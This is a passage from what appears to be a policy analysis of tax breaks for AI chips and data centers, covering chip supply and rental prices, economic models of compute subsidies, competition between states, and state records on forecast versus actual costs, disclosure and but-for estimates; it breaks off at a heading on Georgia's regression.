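For most of 2026, the evidence pointed toward the scarce case. In April, UDN's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺* reported TrendForce research that found TSMC was the only supplier of 3-nanometer chips. SemiAnalysis did not expect TSMC to meet demand fully for at least two years, because TSMC first had to build and equip new factory space, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that TSMC's most advanced production and packaging were still in short supply in September. In October, TSMC raised its forecast of sales growth for the year to 44 percent but left its investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

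Supply was not completely fixed, since TSMC can make AI chips on lines that would otherwise make phone chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers for smartphones would yield about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin GPUs. A subsidy for AI chips could therefore make phones more expensive.

Rental prices for AI chips rose and then fell. Rents for Nvidia's B200 chips increased 120 percent from January to October, according to figures from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. On November 17, Kress described demand as "far exceeding supply", NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reported. But at the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". One executive put the recent fall in multi-year rents for some of the most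 advanced chips at 30 to 40 percent, and hourly B200 rents fell 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24, according to the account in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*.

It is too early to say that the shortage is over. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* notes that firms that track rental prices found them fairly stable, though their data come mostly from smaller cloud companies rather than the giants that dominate demand. Idle servers would still change who gains from a tax break, because a seller with unsold capacity can supply more without raising its price. None of these reports measures an elasticity, but buyers would probably have kept more of the benefit of a tax exemption in early December than in October.

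A one-year credit introduced during a shortage would mostly benefit sellers. Buyers would eventually receive more of the benefit from a permanent exemption, provided that chipmakers keep adding capacity. TSMC plans to expand its advanced packaging capacity by more than 60 percent in 2027, which TrendForce expected to ease the shortage slightly.

### A subsidy for fine-tuning

Computing passes through several companies before it reaches a user, and each sets a price. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models the effects of a subsidy in such a chain. One provider owns a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that other companies adapt. Two competing firms pay the provider to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and pay again each time a customer uses the result. The paper's example is legal assistants built on OpenAI's models.

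Each unit of data improves the product by the same amount, but costs rise with the square of the quantity. Fine-tuning on V units costs the provider c_F × V² in computing, and preparing the data costs the firm c_V × V². Demand rises linearly with quality and falls linearly with price. The government pays a fixed percentage of the provider's computing cost for fine-tuning.

The provider responds by charging less for fine-tuning. Firms then use more data, the products improve, and consumers always gain. Qian and colleagues call the subsidy cost-effective if the consumers' gain exceeds the public spending. They prove that this can happen only when c_F + 2c_V is below a certain threshold. Above it, fine-tuning remains so expensive that firms add little data, and the improvement is worth less than the subsidy. (A later passage in the paper recommends subsidies when costs are high, which contradicts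 this proof.)

The size of the effect is easiest to see when the two firms serve separate customers, because the equations simplify and the threshold becomes exactly 1. The next table shows the gains from a 25 percent subsidy in that version. In the low-cost case, c_F is 0.2 and c_V is 0.3, so the sum is 0.8. The high-cost case doubles both.

| Gain per dollar of subsidy | Low costs (sum 0.8) | High costs (sum 1.6) |
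|---|---|---|
| Consumers | $1.18 | $0.67 |
| Provider | $0.83 | $0.91 |
| The two firms | $0.31 | $0.61 |

Even when costs are low, a larger subsidy can exceed what consumers gain from it. At a 75 percent subsidy, consumers gain only about 88 cents per dollar of subsidy. More generally, the paper finds that as the subsidy rate increases, the net benefit first rises, then falls and finally becomes negative.

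The gains in each column add up to more than $2 per dollar spent. The provider and the firms both charge more than their costs, which leads to too little fine-tuning, and a subsidy corrects part of that. The high-cost subsidy fails the paper's test only because the test doesn't count profits, so a government that cared as much about AI companies' profits as about consumers would approve it.

The provider gains from the subsidy in every case. The two firms can lose from it when they compete for the same customers and computing costs are high. Better products lead to more use, the provider raises its price per use, and the firms also spend more on preparing data.

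These results all concern fine-tuning. In the economic model, the foundation model's quality is fixed and running it costs nothing, so the results apply only loosely to a tax break on the accelerators that train frontier models. The cost terms are also abstract, and nobody has converted the threshold into dollars, so Chinese cities that already pay part of companies' computing bills cannot use the economic model to tell which side of the threshold they are on.

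### A subsidy for using a model

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a subsidy further down the supply chain. An application company pays a developer a fee each time it uses the developer's model, and the government reimburses part of the fee. The developer chooses whether to charge a high or a low fee and how open to make the model, for example by releasing documentation, tools or the model itself. Greater openness makes the model cheaper to adapt.

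A rival developer arrives in a second period. Openness makes it easier for the application company to switch, because some of the published material also works with the rival's model. Experience with the first model discourages switching, because it makes further adaptation of that model cheaper. If this learning effect is strong enough, the first developer charges the low fee at first so that the company gains experience and stays later.

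A subsidy can upset that plan. The application company uses the model more, and the developer collects its full fee on every use, so the high fee becomes more attractive. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. If the developer switches from the low fee to the high one, the application company's net payment rises from 0.8 before the subsidy to 2.0 after it. The developer also makes the model less open.

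The paper uses k for the strength of learning. At k = 0.185, its equations imply that the application company puts about 40 percent less effort into adapting the model in the first period and about 5 percent less in the second. The developer gains about 41 cents for each dollar the government spends, while the application company and its users are worse off than they would be without the subsidy.

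In the example, this outcome occurs only when k is between about 0.180 and 0.187, though the model allows values up to about 0.255. When k is between 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy leads the developer to open its model fully, and both developers, the application company and consumers all gain, before counting the public cost. At all other values, the developer leaves its fee unchanged, so the application company receives the whole subsidy.

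That pattern arises partly because the model allows only two fees. A developer that could charge any amount and had only one period to consider would raise its fee by half the subsidy. Partial capture may therefore be more common, and complete reversals less common, than in the model.

Xu and colleagues caution that their result covers payments for each use of a model, and that grants of computing or infrastructure would need a separate analysis. But their broader point that a government checking only prices can miss a loss of quality still applies to a tax break on racks. For example, a cloud company could pass on its whole tax saving in the hourly rate, then offer less technical support or make customers wait longer for machines.

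### What only the company knows

So far, every buyer has received the same subsidy. A government would prefer to pay only the companies whose decisions depend on the subsidy, but it cannot tell which ones those are. A company knows how it ranks its possible sites and what each would cost. The government sees an application that names a rival location, and a company that has already chosen its site can submit the same application.

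In the earlier example of ten $10 billion clusters, three come only because of the exemption. Suppose each of those three companies needs a subsidy of at least $400 million to come, while the other seven have already committed to the state. All ten say they will go elsewhere without one.

A state that could tell the mobile companies from the committed ones would pay only the three mobile companies. It would spend $1.2 billion, or 4 cents for each dollar of the $30 billion in investment it attracted. The uniform 6 percent exemption costs $6 billion, of which $4.2 billion goes to companies that would have come anyway and $600 million gives the mobile companies more than they needed. The state could cut the exemption to 4 percent and still attract all three. That would cost $4 billion, or about 13 cents per additional dollar of investment, and $2.8 billion of it would still go to the committed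 companies.

A capped budget limits the loss. If the state sets aside $1.2 billion and chooses three of the ten companies at random, it picks on average 0.9 mobile companies and still pays about 13 cents per additional dollar. If it pays the earliest applicants, it may do worse, because a committed company is likely to have its land and plans ready first. The cap helps select mobile companies only if officials rank applicants by evidence that they have not yet committed. Signed power contracts and transformer orders are useful signs of commitment, but companies that learn these disqualify them have a reason to delay signing.

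Instead of relying on officials' judgment, the state could hold an auction, asking each company for the smallest subsidy it would accept and paying the three lowest bidders. The committed companies need no subsidy, so they can always underbid the mobile ones. With seven of them competing for three awards, the bids fall toward zero. The state saves nearly all its money but attracts no additional cluster. If it offers ten awards to bring in the mobile companies too, nobody has to compete, and the committed companies can also ask for $400 million.

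An auction works better when the state buys something that no company would provide for free. For example, the state could invite bids to reserve a tenth of a cluster's computing time for public research. Every bidder would be giving up time it could have sold, and the company with the most idle capacity could offer the lowest price. The state would not need to know whether the cluster would have come without the payment, because it would be paying for research time rather than the building. But it would have to check that researchers received the time.

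### Competition between places

A state that understands all this may still offer a tax break to every applicant because it expects its neighbors to do the same. For example, a cluster might be worth $300 million in revenue and other benefits to whichever of two states gets it. The company has no preference between the sites and chooses at random if the offers match. The table shows each state's expected gain, in millions of dollars, when each can offer either nothing or a $100 million tax break.

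| | State B offers nothing | State B offers a break |
|---|---|---|
| State A offers nothing | A gets 150, B gets 150 | A gets 0, B gets 200 |
| State A offers a break | A gets 200, B gets 0 | A gets 100, B gets 100 |

Each state does better by offering the break, whatever the other does. When both offer it, each can expect $100 million instead of $150 million, and the company would have built the cluster in one of the two states without a break. If the states can raise their offers, they have reason to keep raising them until the break approaches $300 million, when the company receives nearly all of the cluster's value to the state that hosts it.

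Differences between sites weaken the company's bargaining position. Suppose building in State B saves the company $250 million because power is available sooner. Even if State A offers the full $300 million, State B can win with slightly more than $50 million. A state with spare power may therefore need to offer only a small tax break, but it can easily offer too much if it does not know how much the company values its site.

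Competition can also direct investment to where it brings the greatest benefit, because a struggling region may value a cluster more than a prosperous one does and outbid it. This argument is strongest when officials bid what the project is worth to residents. An official who gets credit for the announcement and leaves office before the revenue loss appears may bid more than that.

A state gains little by ending its tax breaks alone unless its sites would attract companies anyway. An agreement between states could stop the bidding, but each state would have an incentive to break it. Senator Moreno's proposed federal tax would stop the bidding without an agreement, because it would cancel whatever a state offered.

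If every state offers the same 6 percent exemption, no state has an advantage, and the only effect is to make racks cheaper. This leads to some new investment, but probably not much. In the scarce case above, the world gains only 1.4 percent more racks if all buyers receive the exemption, so the policy costs $4.33 for each dollar of computing it adds worldwide. A single state, by contrast, can pay 20 cents for each dollar of investment it attracts, at a but-for share of 30 percent. A national government's cost falls between these figures because it gains from clusters that would otherwise have gone abroad, though other countries can respond with their own tax breaks.

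Theory cannot supply the figures needed to settle these questions. Falling AI prices offer a hint about demand. Kress said that the price of tokens, the units in which AI services measure use, fell by nearly 60 percent between May and November 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). World Journal cites measures that show overall AI spending is flat. An elasticity of demand of about 1 would produce flat spending as prices fall, but many other things changed in those months, and demand for tokens is not the same as demand for chips. Studies of how earlier investment credits affected the prices of other equipment offer a more direct comparison.

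These models also cannot show how many companies would have come anyway, or whether more computing is worth its cost. Paying $4.33 for each extra dollar of racks looks wasteful if the racks only earn money for their owners, but it could be reasonable if the computing greatly benefits people who do not pay for it, such as patients who receive a new drug.

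## Government records: forecasts, actual costs and disclosure

Texas, Ohio and Georgia have each found that their data center tax breaks would cost roughly eight to twelve times what officials had forecast. State records like these measure the total revenue a government gives up (sI in the earlier formula). They don't measure the but-for share or separate AI hardware from other data center equipment.

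### Early figures and later ones

The table compares two official figures for the same year in each of four states.

| State and year | Early figure | Later figure | Ratio | What the later figure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, fiscal 2022 | $81 million | $411 million | 5.1 | Estimate by a revised method |
| Georgia, fiscal 2026 | $327 million | $2.5 billion | 7.6 | New forecast |
| Texas, fiscal 2025 | $130 million | $1.0 billion | 7.8 | New forecast |
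| Ohio, 2025 | $136 million | $1.57 billion | 11.6 | Actual cost |

Ohio offers the firmest comparison between forecast and actual costs. The Ohio Department of Taxation's *Tax Expenditure Report* put the cost of the state's data center tax exemption at $130.4 million in fiscal 2024 and forecast small increases, to $135.8 million in 2025 and $141.8 million in 2026. The department later calculated that the exemption had cost $554.9 million in 2024 and $1,568.7 million in 2025, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. These later figures may be for calendar years, but that would hardly affect the comparison for 2025, because the forecasts for fiscal 2025 and 2026 are so close. If they are for fiscal years, the department also underestimated the cost for a year that had already ended. It published its report in November 2024, four months after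 fiscal 2024 ended, and its figure for that year was less than a quarter of the actual cost.

Ohio lawmakers use these forecasts to write the state's two-year budgets. In the latest budget, they voted to end the exemption to help pay for an income tax cut, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal. Both had an official forecast that was less than a tenth of the actual cost. The forecast also left out lost local sales taxes, which totaled $446 million in 2025, according to Signal Ohio. The combined state and local loss was about $2 billion, slightly more than Virginia's in fiscal 2025.

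Ohio would have collected only part of this money if the exemption had not existed. The Department of Taxation explains that its figures measure the benefit companies received, and that a repeal would change what they buy. If the but-for share were 30 percent, the state would have collected about $1.1 billion in 2025 without the exemption.

The Texas comptroller estimated in February 2023 that the state's tax exemption for data centers would cost about $130 million in fiscal 2025, then raised the estimate to $1 billion in January 2025. The fiscal year was not yet over, so both figures are forecasts. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025) gives both figures. It is a report from Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that wants states to cancel these exemptions. The Texas Tribune reports that the annual cost was between $5 million and $30 million from 2014 to 2022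 and passed $150 million in 2023. The comptroller now expects the state to give up $3.2 billion over the next two years, which the newspaper considers far too low given how many data centers are under construction.

In May 2025, Georgia's budget office forecast that sales tax exemptions for data centers would cost $327 million in fiscal 2026. Eight months later, it raised the forecast to $2.5 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026).

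*Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the state's auditors, put the 2026 cost at $625 million about two months before that story. The study covers one of the state's two exemption programs and counts only state taxes, while the budget office covers both programs and includes local taxes. Local governments account for $1.1 billion of the budget office's figure, according to a summary of Good Jobs First's latest report in AutoInformed. The remaining state taxes, about $1.4 billion, are still more than twice the study's estimate. The second program, which covers bulk purchases of computer equipment, may explain the remaining difference, or the two teams may have expected different amounts of construction.

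Virginia officials first expected the state's data center tax exemption to cost $2.1 million a year and later forecast $56.6 million for fiscal 2021, according to *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026) by The Commonwealth Institute, a policy group that favors taxing data centers more. Data center operators reported a benefit of $1.292 billion in fiscal 2024 and $1.941 billion in fiscal 2025.

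Virginia has also published conflicting figures for past years. LeRoy and Tarczynska cite the state's annual financial statements, which list a cost of $732.8 million for fiscal 2024. Those statements count only state taxes, but that explains only part of the difference from the $1,292 million that operators reported. Legislative auditors found that the state bore about 74 percent of the total loss in fiscal 2023. At the same share, the state's loss in fiscal 2024 would have been about $950 million, over $200 million more than the amount in its financial statements.

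### Why costs outran the forecasts

None of the state programs that LeRoy and Tarczynska examined limited how much a company could save or how much revenue the state could lose in a year. A legislature sets a grant program's budget, and officials stop making awards when the money runs out. Under an uncapped exemption, the state commits only to a tax rate, so its revenue loss depends on how much companies choose to buy. Nearly every new data center also meets the old eligibility thresholds.

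Mihalik (2026), the director of Ohio's Department of Development, told legislators that the department had tax exemption agreements with 18 companies. Early agreements often exempted all qualifying purchases for up to 40 years, while recent ones generally exempt half for 10 to 15 years. In a spreadsheet that two lawmakers gave to Signal Ohio, the department valued all the exemptions at $2.3 billion, including $600 million each for affiliates of Google, Meta and Amazon. The department warned in the spreadsheet that the final cost could be "significantly higher" because the exemptions had no cap.

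The warning was justified, because Ohio gave up $2.1 billion in state sales tax in 2024 and 2025 alone, nearly as much as the spreadsheet's total for agreements that run as late as 2058. At the state's rate of 5.75 percent, a $600 million exemption covers about $10.4 billion of purchases. The $10 billion cluster in the earlier example contains $6.7 billion of racks, so a company that built it would exceed $10.4 billion in purchases the first time it replaced the racks.

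At a state senator's request, Wisconsin's Legislative Fiscal Bureau estimated that four planned data centers would cost the state $1.5 billion in sales tax during construction and $269 million a year afterward, according to AutoInformed. The annual losses would add up to more than the construction loss in less than six years. Companies normally announce the cost of construction, so forecasts based on their announcements can leave out later purchases of replacement equipment.

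More expensive hardware also raises the cost. LeRoy and Tarczynska point out that GPUs for AI cost more than ordinary processors and use more electricity, which some states also exempt. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), the number of operators that claimed the exemption rose 17 percent between fiscal 2024 and 2025, from 48 to 56, while their exempt purchases rose 53 percent, from $21.7 billion to $33.2 billion. Average purchases per operator therefore grew about 31 percent, from $451 million to $592 million. The report does not separate higher prices from larger orders, or new machines from replacements, so AI's part in the increase remains unknown.

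Fortune (2026) reports that Ohio also based its forecast on past costs. The forecast rises by about 4 percent a year, but the actual cost rose by 183 percent between 2024 and 2025. Zach Schiller, an economist at the think tank Policy Matters Ohio, had long argued that the state's estimates were too low.

Past costs are an especially poor guide when a few companies claim most of the benefit, because one new campus can change the total. In Virginia, Ohio and Indiana, a forecaster would learn more from a few companies' construction plans than from ten years of tax data. The Commonwealth Institute cites a finding by Virginia's legislative auditors that five companies received 82 percent of the benefit in 2023. The auditors put the total for that fiscal year at $928.6 million, so the five companies received an average of about $152 million each. Google, Meta and Amazon account for 78 percent of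 the value in Ohio's spreadsheet. In Indiana, Amazon alone received more than 83 percent of the benefit in 2025, according to AutoInformed.

Concentrated benefits also make regulatory capture more likely. A company that saves $152 million a year can afford to lobby heavily to keep an exemption, while the cost to each resident is small. The records show that a few companies have a lot at stake, but not how much they influenced the law.

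### Virginia's reporting law

Virginia's economic development agency used to collect data only from companies in their first performance period, so officials did not know how much equipment companies bought after meeting their initial commitments, as they replaced and expanded their systems. Legislative auditors complained that this made the program hard to evaluate. A 2021 law extended the reporting requirement to every company that uses the exemption, and the agency introduced the new rules in January 2022. LeRoy and Tarczynska attribute the increase in the fiscal 2022 estimate, from $81 million to $411 million, to a new method. The new company reports may also have contributed, since they began to arrive at about that time.

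Each operator now reports its jobs, wages, investment, exempt purchases and tax savings every year. For fiscal 2025, Virginia received 62 reports covering $48.6 billion of investment, 68 percent of which was exempt equipment and software. That is close to the share of a cluster's cost that Carpinelli and colleagues assign to server racks, although Virginia also exempts chillers and backup generators. The published categories do not separate accelerators from other servers.

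The Department of Taxation cautions that neither it nor the economic development agency independently validated these figures. The reported tax benefit equals 5.9 percent of reported exempt purchases in fiscal 2025 and 6.0 percent in 2024. These percentages are close to the 6 percent sales tax rate in Loudoun County, which has the state's largest cluster of data centers, so the totals are consistent with each other. This comparison would not reveal whether a company had reported ineligible equipment and the tax on it.

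The department found that some companies claimed a larger exemption than their reported equipment would justify. At a 6 percent tax rate, for example, a company that reports $100 million of exempt equipment should save about $6 million. If it claims $7 million, it must have bought nearly $17 million more without paying tax. The department suggests an innocent explanation, that some companies listed tax-exempt chillers under construction costs. Relabeling ineligible purchases as exempt would produce the same discrepancy, and an auditor would need the company's invoices to tell which had happened.

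Outsiders cannot investigate these cases because the law forbids the state to publish figures that could identify a business. The law does let the economic development agency release each operator's job numbers and the range its investment falls in, but the agency must consult the operators on the format, which gives those receiving the benefit some influence over what the public learns about them.

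The agency that collects the data also negotiates the agreements and promotes investment in Virginia. In a letter accompanying the report, the agency urges lawmakers to keep the state's incentives competitive, citing its own calculation that the exemption brings in more tax than it costs. This is a reason to have another office check the figures, though it does not make them wrong.

The reports also arrive late. The Virginia Department of Taxation (2025) told legislators in a letter that it would miss its October 1 deadline, which was also the due date for companies' own reports. It published the biennial report in January 2026, eighteen months after the end of the first fiscal year it covered. The report omits local incentives because companies do not have to report them, so readers cannot see how often the same racks also receive a property tax abatement. The data so far cover four years,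 less than the five years the agency estimates for a full cycle of equipment replacement.

### Gaps in other states' records

Georgia also requires annual reports, but Justice and Shepherd found that some companies had not filed theirs and others could amend theirs later. For some years, the two researchers had to estimate construction and equipment spending themselves. An earlier study, in 2022, had no usable data from the tax department because too few companies had claimed the exemption for the state to publish a total, so its researchers used press releases, company websites and interviews with industry representatives. The legislature extended the exemption that year.

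Confidentiality rules can hide a program's cost while the program is still small enough to change easily. Ohio will not release figures from before 2024 because fewer than ten companies claimed the exemption in those years. According to LeRoy and Tarczynska, Indiana officials gave a similar reason in 2024 for declining to provide a cost, though they predicted it would be significant. By 2025 the exemption had cost Indiana $655 million. A total for three companies does reveal something about each of them, and any of the three could use its own figure to make a good guess at the others', but the public pays for the exemption regardless of how many companies use it.

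Other gaps arise because states report costs infrequently or stop reporting them. Iowa estimates the cost of its tax breaks only every five years, and the latest figure available to LeRoy and Tarczynska was $151 million for 2020. Illinois's program cost $10 million in 2020 and recently reached $1 billion, according to The Texas Tribune, but in fiscal 2023 the state stopped including the revenue loss in its annual report on the program (Hong 2026, *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*).

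Nevada goes further than Virginia by auditing what companies report. But as of January 2025, the state had completed audits of only three of the 13 data centers with active tax abatements, according to The Nevada Independent. The published results cover jobs, wages and capital spending, but officials would not give reporters the audits themselves.

### What the accounting rule covers

In 2015, the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, a private organization that writes accounting standards for state and local governments, issued Statement 77, which is supposed to make these losses public in every state. It requires governments that follow the board's standards to describe their tax abatement programs in their annual financial statements and report how much revenue each program cost them that year. A county or school district must also report the revenue it lost through another government's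 abatement agreements.

This matters for data centers because a state exemption usually covers local sales taxes too. Local officials may have no part in the decision and no easy way to learn what it cost them. LeRoy and Tarczynska found in 2025 that only three states regularly separated state losses from local ones. The Washington State Department of Revenue publishes a spreadsheet of losses for each affected jurisdiction, with a "D" in place of confidential amounts, according to its *Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB) Statement No. 77*.

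Whether a data center exemption falls under the rule depends on how the state grants it. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board's *Tax Abatement Disclosures* (2015) defines an abatement as a reduction in tax revenue that results from an agreement. The government promises to give up the revenue, and the recipient promises to do something beneficial after the agreement is made. The agreement need not be written or enforceable, and the program's name does not matter. If a company invests first and then applies for a tax reduction, the rule normally does not apply.

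Virginia's exemption appears to meet this definition because an operator signs a memorandum that commits it to jobs and investment. Ohio's agreements also appear to meet it. The exemptions in New York and West Virginia probably do not, since Walczak found that they require no commitments. LeRoy and Tarczynska argue that data center exemptions meet the definition because companies promise investment or jobs in return. In its review of fiscal 2018 statements, Good Jobs First noted that the rule leaves out most benefits for which companies qualify automatically, and it considered the rule too narrow for that reason. Its guide to the rule also excludes general sales tax exemptions on business inputs. These limits are compatible with LeRoy and Tarczynska's argument if the company makes a specific promise in return for its data center exemption.

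The requirement for a prior agreement leaves a large loophole. A state could take its tax exemption outside the rule by approving companies only after they had invested, while giving up the same revenue. Some commenters on the draft rule objected that the order of events might make no real difference to a government's finances. The board replied that it needed a clear boundary between abatements and the much larger group of ordinary tax exemptions. An exemption for business equipment by right, as Walczak proposes, would probably also fall outside the rule, since the state would no longer ask companies for promises.

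Good Jobs First reported in April 2026 that 14 states did not disclose the revenue they lost to data center tax breaks, most of them in violation of the rule. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) lists them as Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. Good Jobs First had counted 12 a year earlier. Its 2025 report counted Iowa as disclosing its losses because of the state's 2020 figure, so the increase does not necessarily mean that states became more secretive. Indiana has since released the $655 million figure, but the group still counted 14 states without full annual reporting in its next study.

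States that withhold the information have tended to cite confidentiality. Georgia said in its fiscal 2018 statements that it could not legally disclose abatements, although Good Jobs First found much of the same information scattered through the state's 200-page tax expenditure budget. This differs from arguing that the rule does not cover the exemption. Statement 77 lets a government omit information that it cannot legally disclose, but the government must still describe what it omitted and identify the law that prevents disclosure. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Note X* repeats this requirement.

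Good Jobs First recommends that a government combine the cost of a confidential program with the cost of others and publish the total. Readers would at least know the overall loss, although a total that also included film production and historic buildings could hide the size of a large data center exemption. The group also wants states to publish the abatements they have left out since fiscal 2017, according to the Tega Cay Sun's *South Carolina Fails To Disclose Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026).

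Governments can comply fully with the rule and still omit information that readers have asked for. In research before the rule, citizen groups, county legislators and bond analysts rated recipients' names and their compliance with commitments as highly important, but the final rule doesn't require governments to disclose either. A school district's statements can therefore show how much it lost to a county's abatements without showing whether one company or twenty received them. The board also decided that the rule's purpose was not to help readers judge whether abatements work.

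### Company names and tax secrecy

A state can publish the total tax revenue it loses without naming the companies that benefit, as Virginia does. Indiana named the companies before it published its loss. In 2025, Good Jobs First's *Cloudy Data, Costly Deals* found that only 11 of the 36 states with special data center exemptions named the companies that received them. Hardy's *Most states don't disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds* lists the 11 as Arizona, Connecticut, Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Nevada, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas, Washington and Wisconsin.

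The Texas comptroller has a database of 121 data centers that receive the state's tax exemption, but refused The Texas Tribune's request for the amount each one saved, citing a state law that protects competitive business information. Companies have a reasonable interest in this secrecy, because a rival could use the tax saved to work out how much equipment they had bought. A state could publish ranges, or release exact amounts after two or three years, when the hardware is no longer new, and still protect much of that information.

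Secrecy often begins before a company claims a subsidy. Hardy reports that data center deals often involve nondisclosure agreements, project code names and subsidiaries that hide the company behind a project. An official who has signed such an agreement cannot tell residents who wants to build, or ask a neighboring state whether the same company is negotiating there. A company may have a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as keeping land prices from rising before it buys a site, but secrecy also makes it easier for the company to exaggerate a rival offer.

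Federal tax benefits are harder to trace. Section 6103 of the tax code generally forbids officials to disclose tax returns or information taken from them. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation publishes national estimates of tax expenditures, but the public cannot see how much a particular cloud company saved by expensing its racks or how much rented computing a developer included in its research credit. The law permits some sharing with state tax agencies, which could compare a company's federal equipment deductions with the purchases it reported for a state exemption, but the public would not see the comparison.

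The European Union requires more disclosure about individual companies. Its State aid rules restrict subsidies that favor particular businesses and require national authorities to publish awards above a certain size. The public register lists the recipient, the granting authority, the date and the amount, although authorities can report tax relief as a range. A reader can search for one company and find awards from several programs, which is impossible with Virginia's totals. The register does not normally include tax rules open to all businesses, so a rule like US expensing would not appear.

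The table compares these reporting systems. None requires a company to disclose which other sites it considered, so the but-for share remains unknown even under the most open system.

| System | Who reports | Who checks | What the public sees | Leak it can help reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's annual company reports | Data center operators | Nobody independently validates the figures | Statewide totals every two years | Relabeling, but only to officials who can see individual reports |
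| Georgia's annual company reports | Companies, though some have not filed | Outside researchers have replaced missing data with estimates | Statewide totals, once enough companies claim | None directly; shows total cost |
| Nevada's audits | The state agency that approves abatements | Auditors, who had finished 3 of 13 data centers by January 2025 | Jobs, wages and capital spending | Benefits paid to companies that broke their commitments |
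| Statement 77 | State and local governments | Each government's financial auditor | Annual cost by program, usually without names | Stacking, in part, through losses to other governments' agreements |
| Federal tax returns | The company that claims the benefit | The IRS, if it audits the return | National totals | None for an individual company |
| EU State aid register | The authority that grants the aid | The European Commission can investigate | Names and amounts, with ranges for tax relief | Stacking by one company |

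## Estimates of how much investment the tax breaks caused

Official estimates of the but-for share, meaning the share of data center investment that would not have happened without the tax exemption, range from 30 percent in Georgia to 90 percent or more in Virginia. Based on Virginia's revenue figures, its exemption pays for itself only if the share is above about 38 percent, so it would pay for itself at Virginia's estimate but not at Georgia's. None of the official estimates separates frontier AI compute from other data center investment, so applying them to it requires inference.

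| Estimate | But-for share | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's legislative auditor, 2019 | Up to 90% | Compared the exemption with operating costs, then used a general scale |
| A later analysis by the same auditor, as Virginia's tax department describes it | Up to 100% | The tax department does not describe one |
| Georgia, 2022 | 90% | Borrowed from Virginia |
| Georgia, 2025 | 30% | Regression on national data |
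| Bartik, 2018, for business incentives in general | 2% to 25% | Review of 34 estimates |

### How Virginia arrived at 90 percent

The Virginia figure comes from *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), a review by Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). The University of Virginia researchers who did the analysis estimated that the exemption had saved data centers about $400 million from fiscal 2010 to 2017, and that it equaled 21 percent of the users' operating costs over a 20-year period. They then used a scale that Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies business incentives, had developed from national evidence. The scale converts the size of an incentive into the share of activity it causes. For 21 percent of operating costs, it gave a share of "up to 90 percent."

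The calculation uses only costs. JLARC acknowledged that it leaves out every other influence on where a company builds, such as power, land and fiber. Although the estimate was "up to" 90 percent, JLARC assumed a share of exactly 90 percent in its own economic model, and the state's 2026 report on the exemption does the same.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the exemption is compared with operating costs or with capital investment. Operating costs normally exclude the purchase of servers, which is most of what a data center spends. Relative to capital investment, the exemption looks far more ordinary. JLARC put its cost at $33 per $1,000 invested, compared with $24 for the average Virginia incentive. Operators reported that it saved them 4 percent of their total investment in fiscal 2025. If the response to a tax break were proportional to its size, and a 21 percent saving caused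 90 percent of the investment, a 4 percent saving would cause only 17 percent. Bartik's scale need not be proportional, so 17 percent is no better an estimate than 90, but the gap shows how sensitive the method is to the choice of comparison.

JLARC also interviewed seven data center companies that used the exemption. A regional technology council that represents the industry had supplied their names. The companies said the exemption decided their choice when two sites cost about the same to develop and run. That may well be true, but the interviews don't show how often two sites are that close in cost, and the but-for share depends on this.

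Investment rose after Virginia broadened the exemption in 2012 and 2016, but cloud computing was also growing rapidly in those years, and JLARC considered the pattern only suggestive. About 28 percent of the investment it tracked appears to have come from data centers that did not use the exemption.

Stephen Moret, who then ran Virginia's economic development agency, praised the review but cautioned that such estimates can rarely be precise. He wrote that outsiders typically do not know how each company weighs its options, so the true return could be materially higher or lower. His caution is more credible because his agency promotes the exemption.

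The higher figure is less well supported. The Virginia Department of Taxation mentions that JLARC more recently put the share as high as 100 percent, but it doesn't name the analysis or explain the method, and it still uses 90 percent in its own calculations. A share of 100 percent would mean that none of the companies using the exemption would have built anything in Virginia without it, but Northern Virginia already had an internet exchange point and a cluster of telecommunications companies around it in the 1990s, well before the state passed its first data center exemption in 2008.

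JLARC's auditors were more cautious in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), writing that it is impossible to determine precisely how much the exemption affects a company's choice of location. They estimated that about 8 percent of the industry's activity in the state comes from data centers that pay the tax, some of which may be too small to qualify for the exemption.

JLARC offered one piece of evidence for a strong effect. Among the largest US data center markets, only those in California and northern New Jersey are in states that charge sales tax and don't exempt data centers. Both markets are small for places so close to Silicon Valley and New York City, as one would expect if companies avoided the tax. But two markets are too few for a strong test, and both differ from Virginia in the price of land and electricity.

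### Georgia's regression

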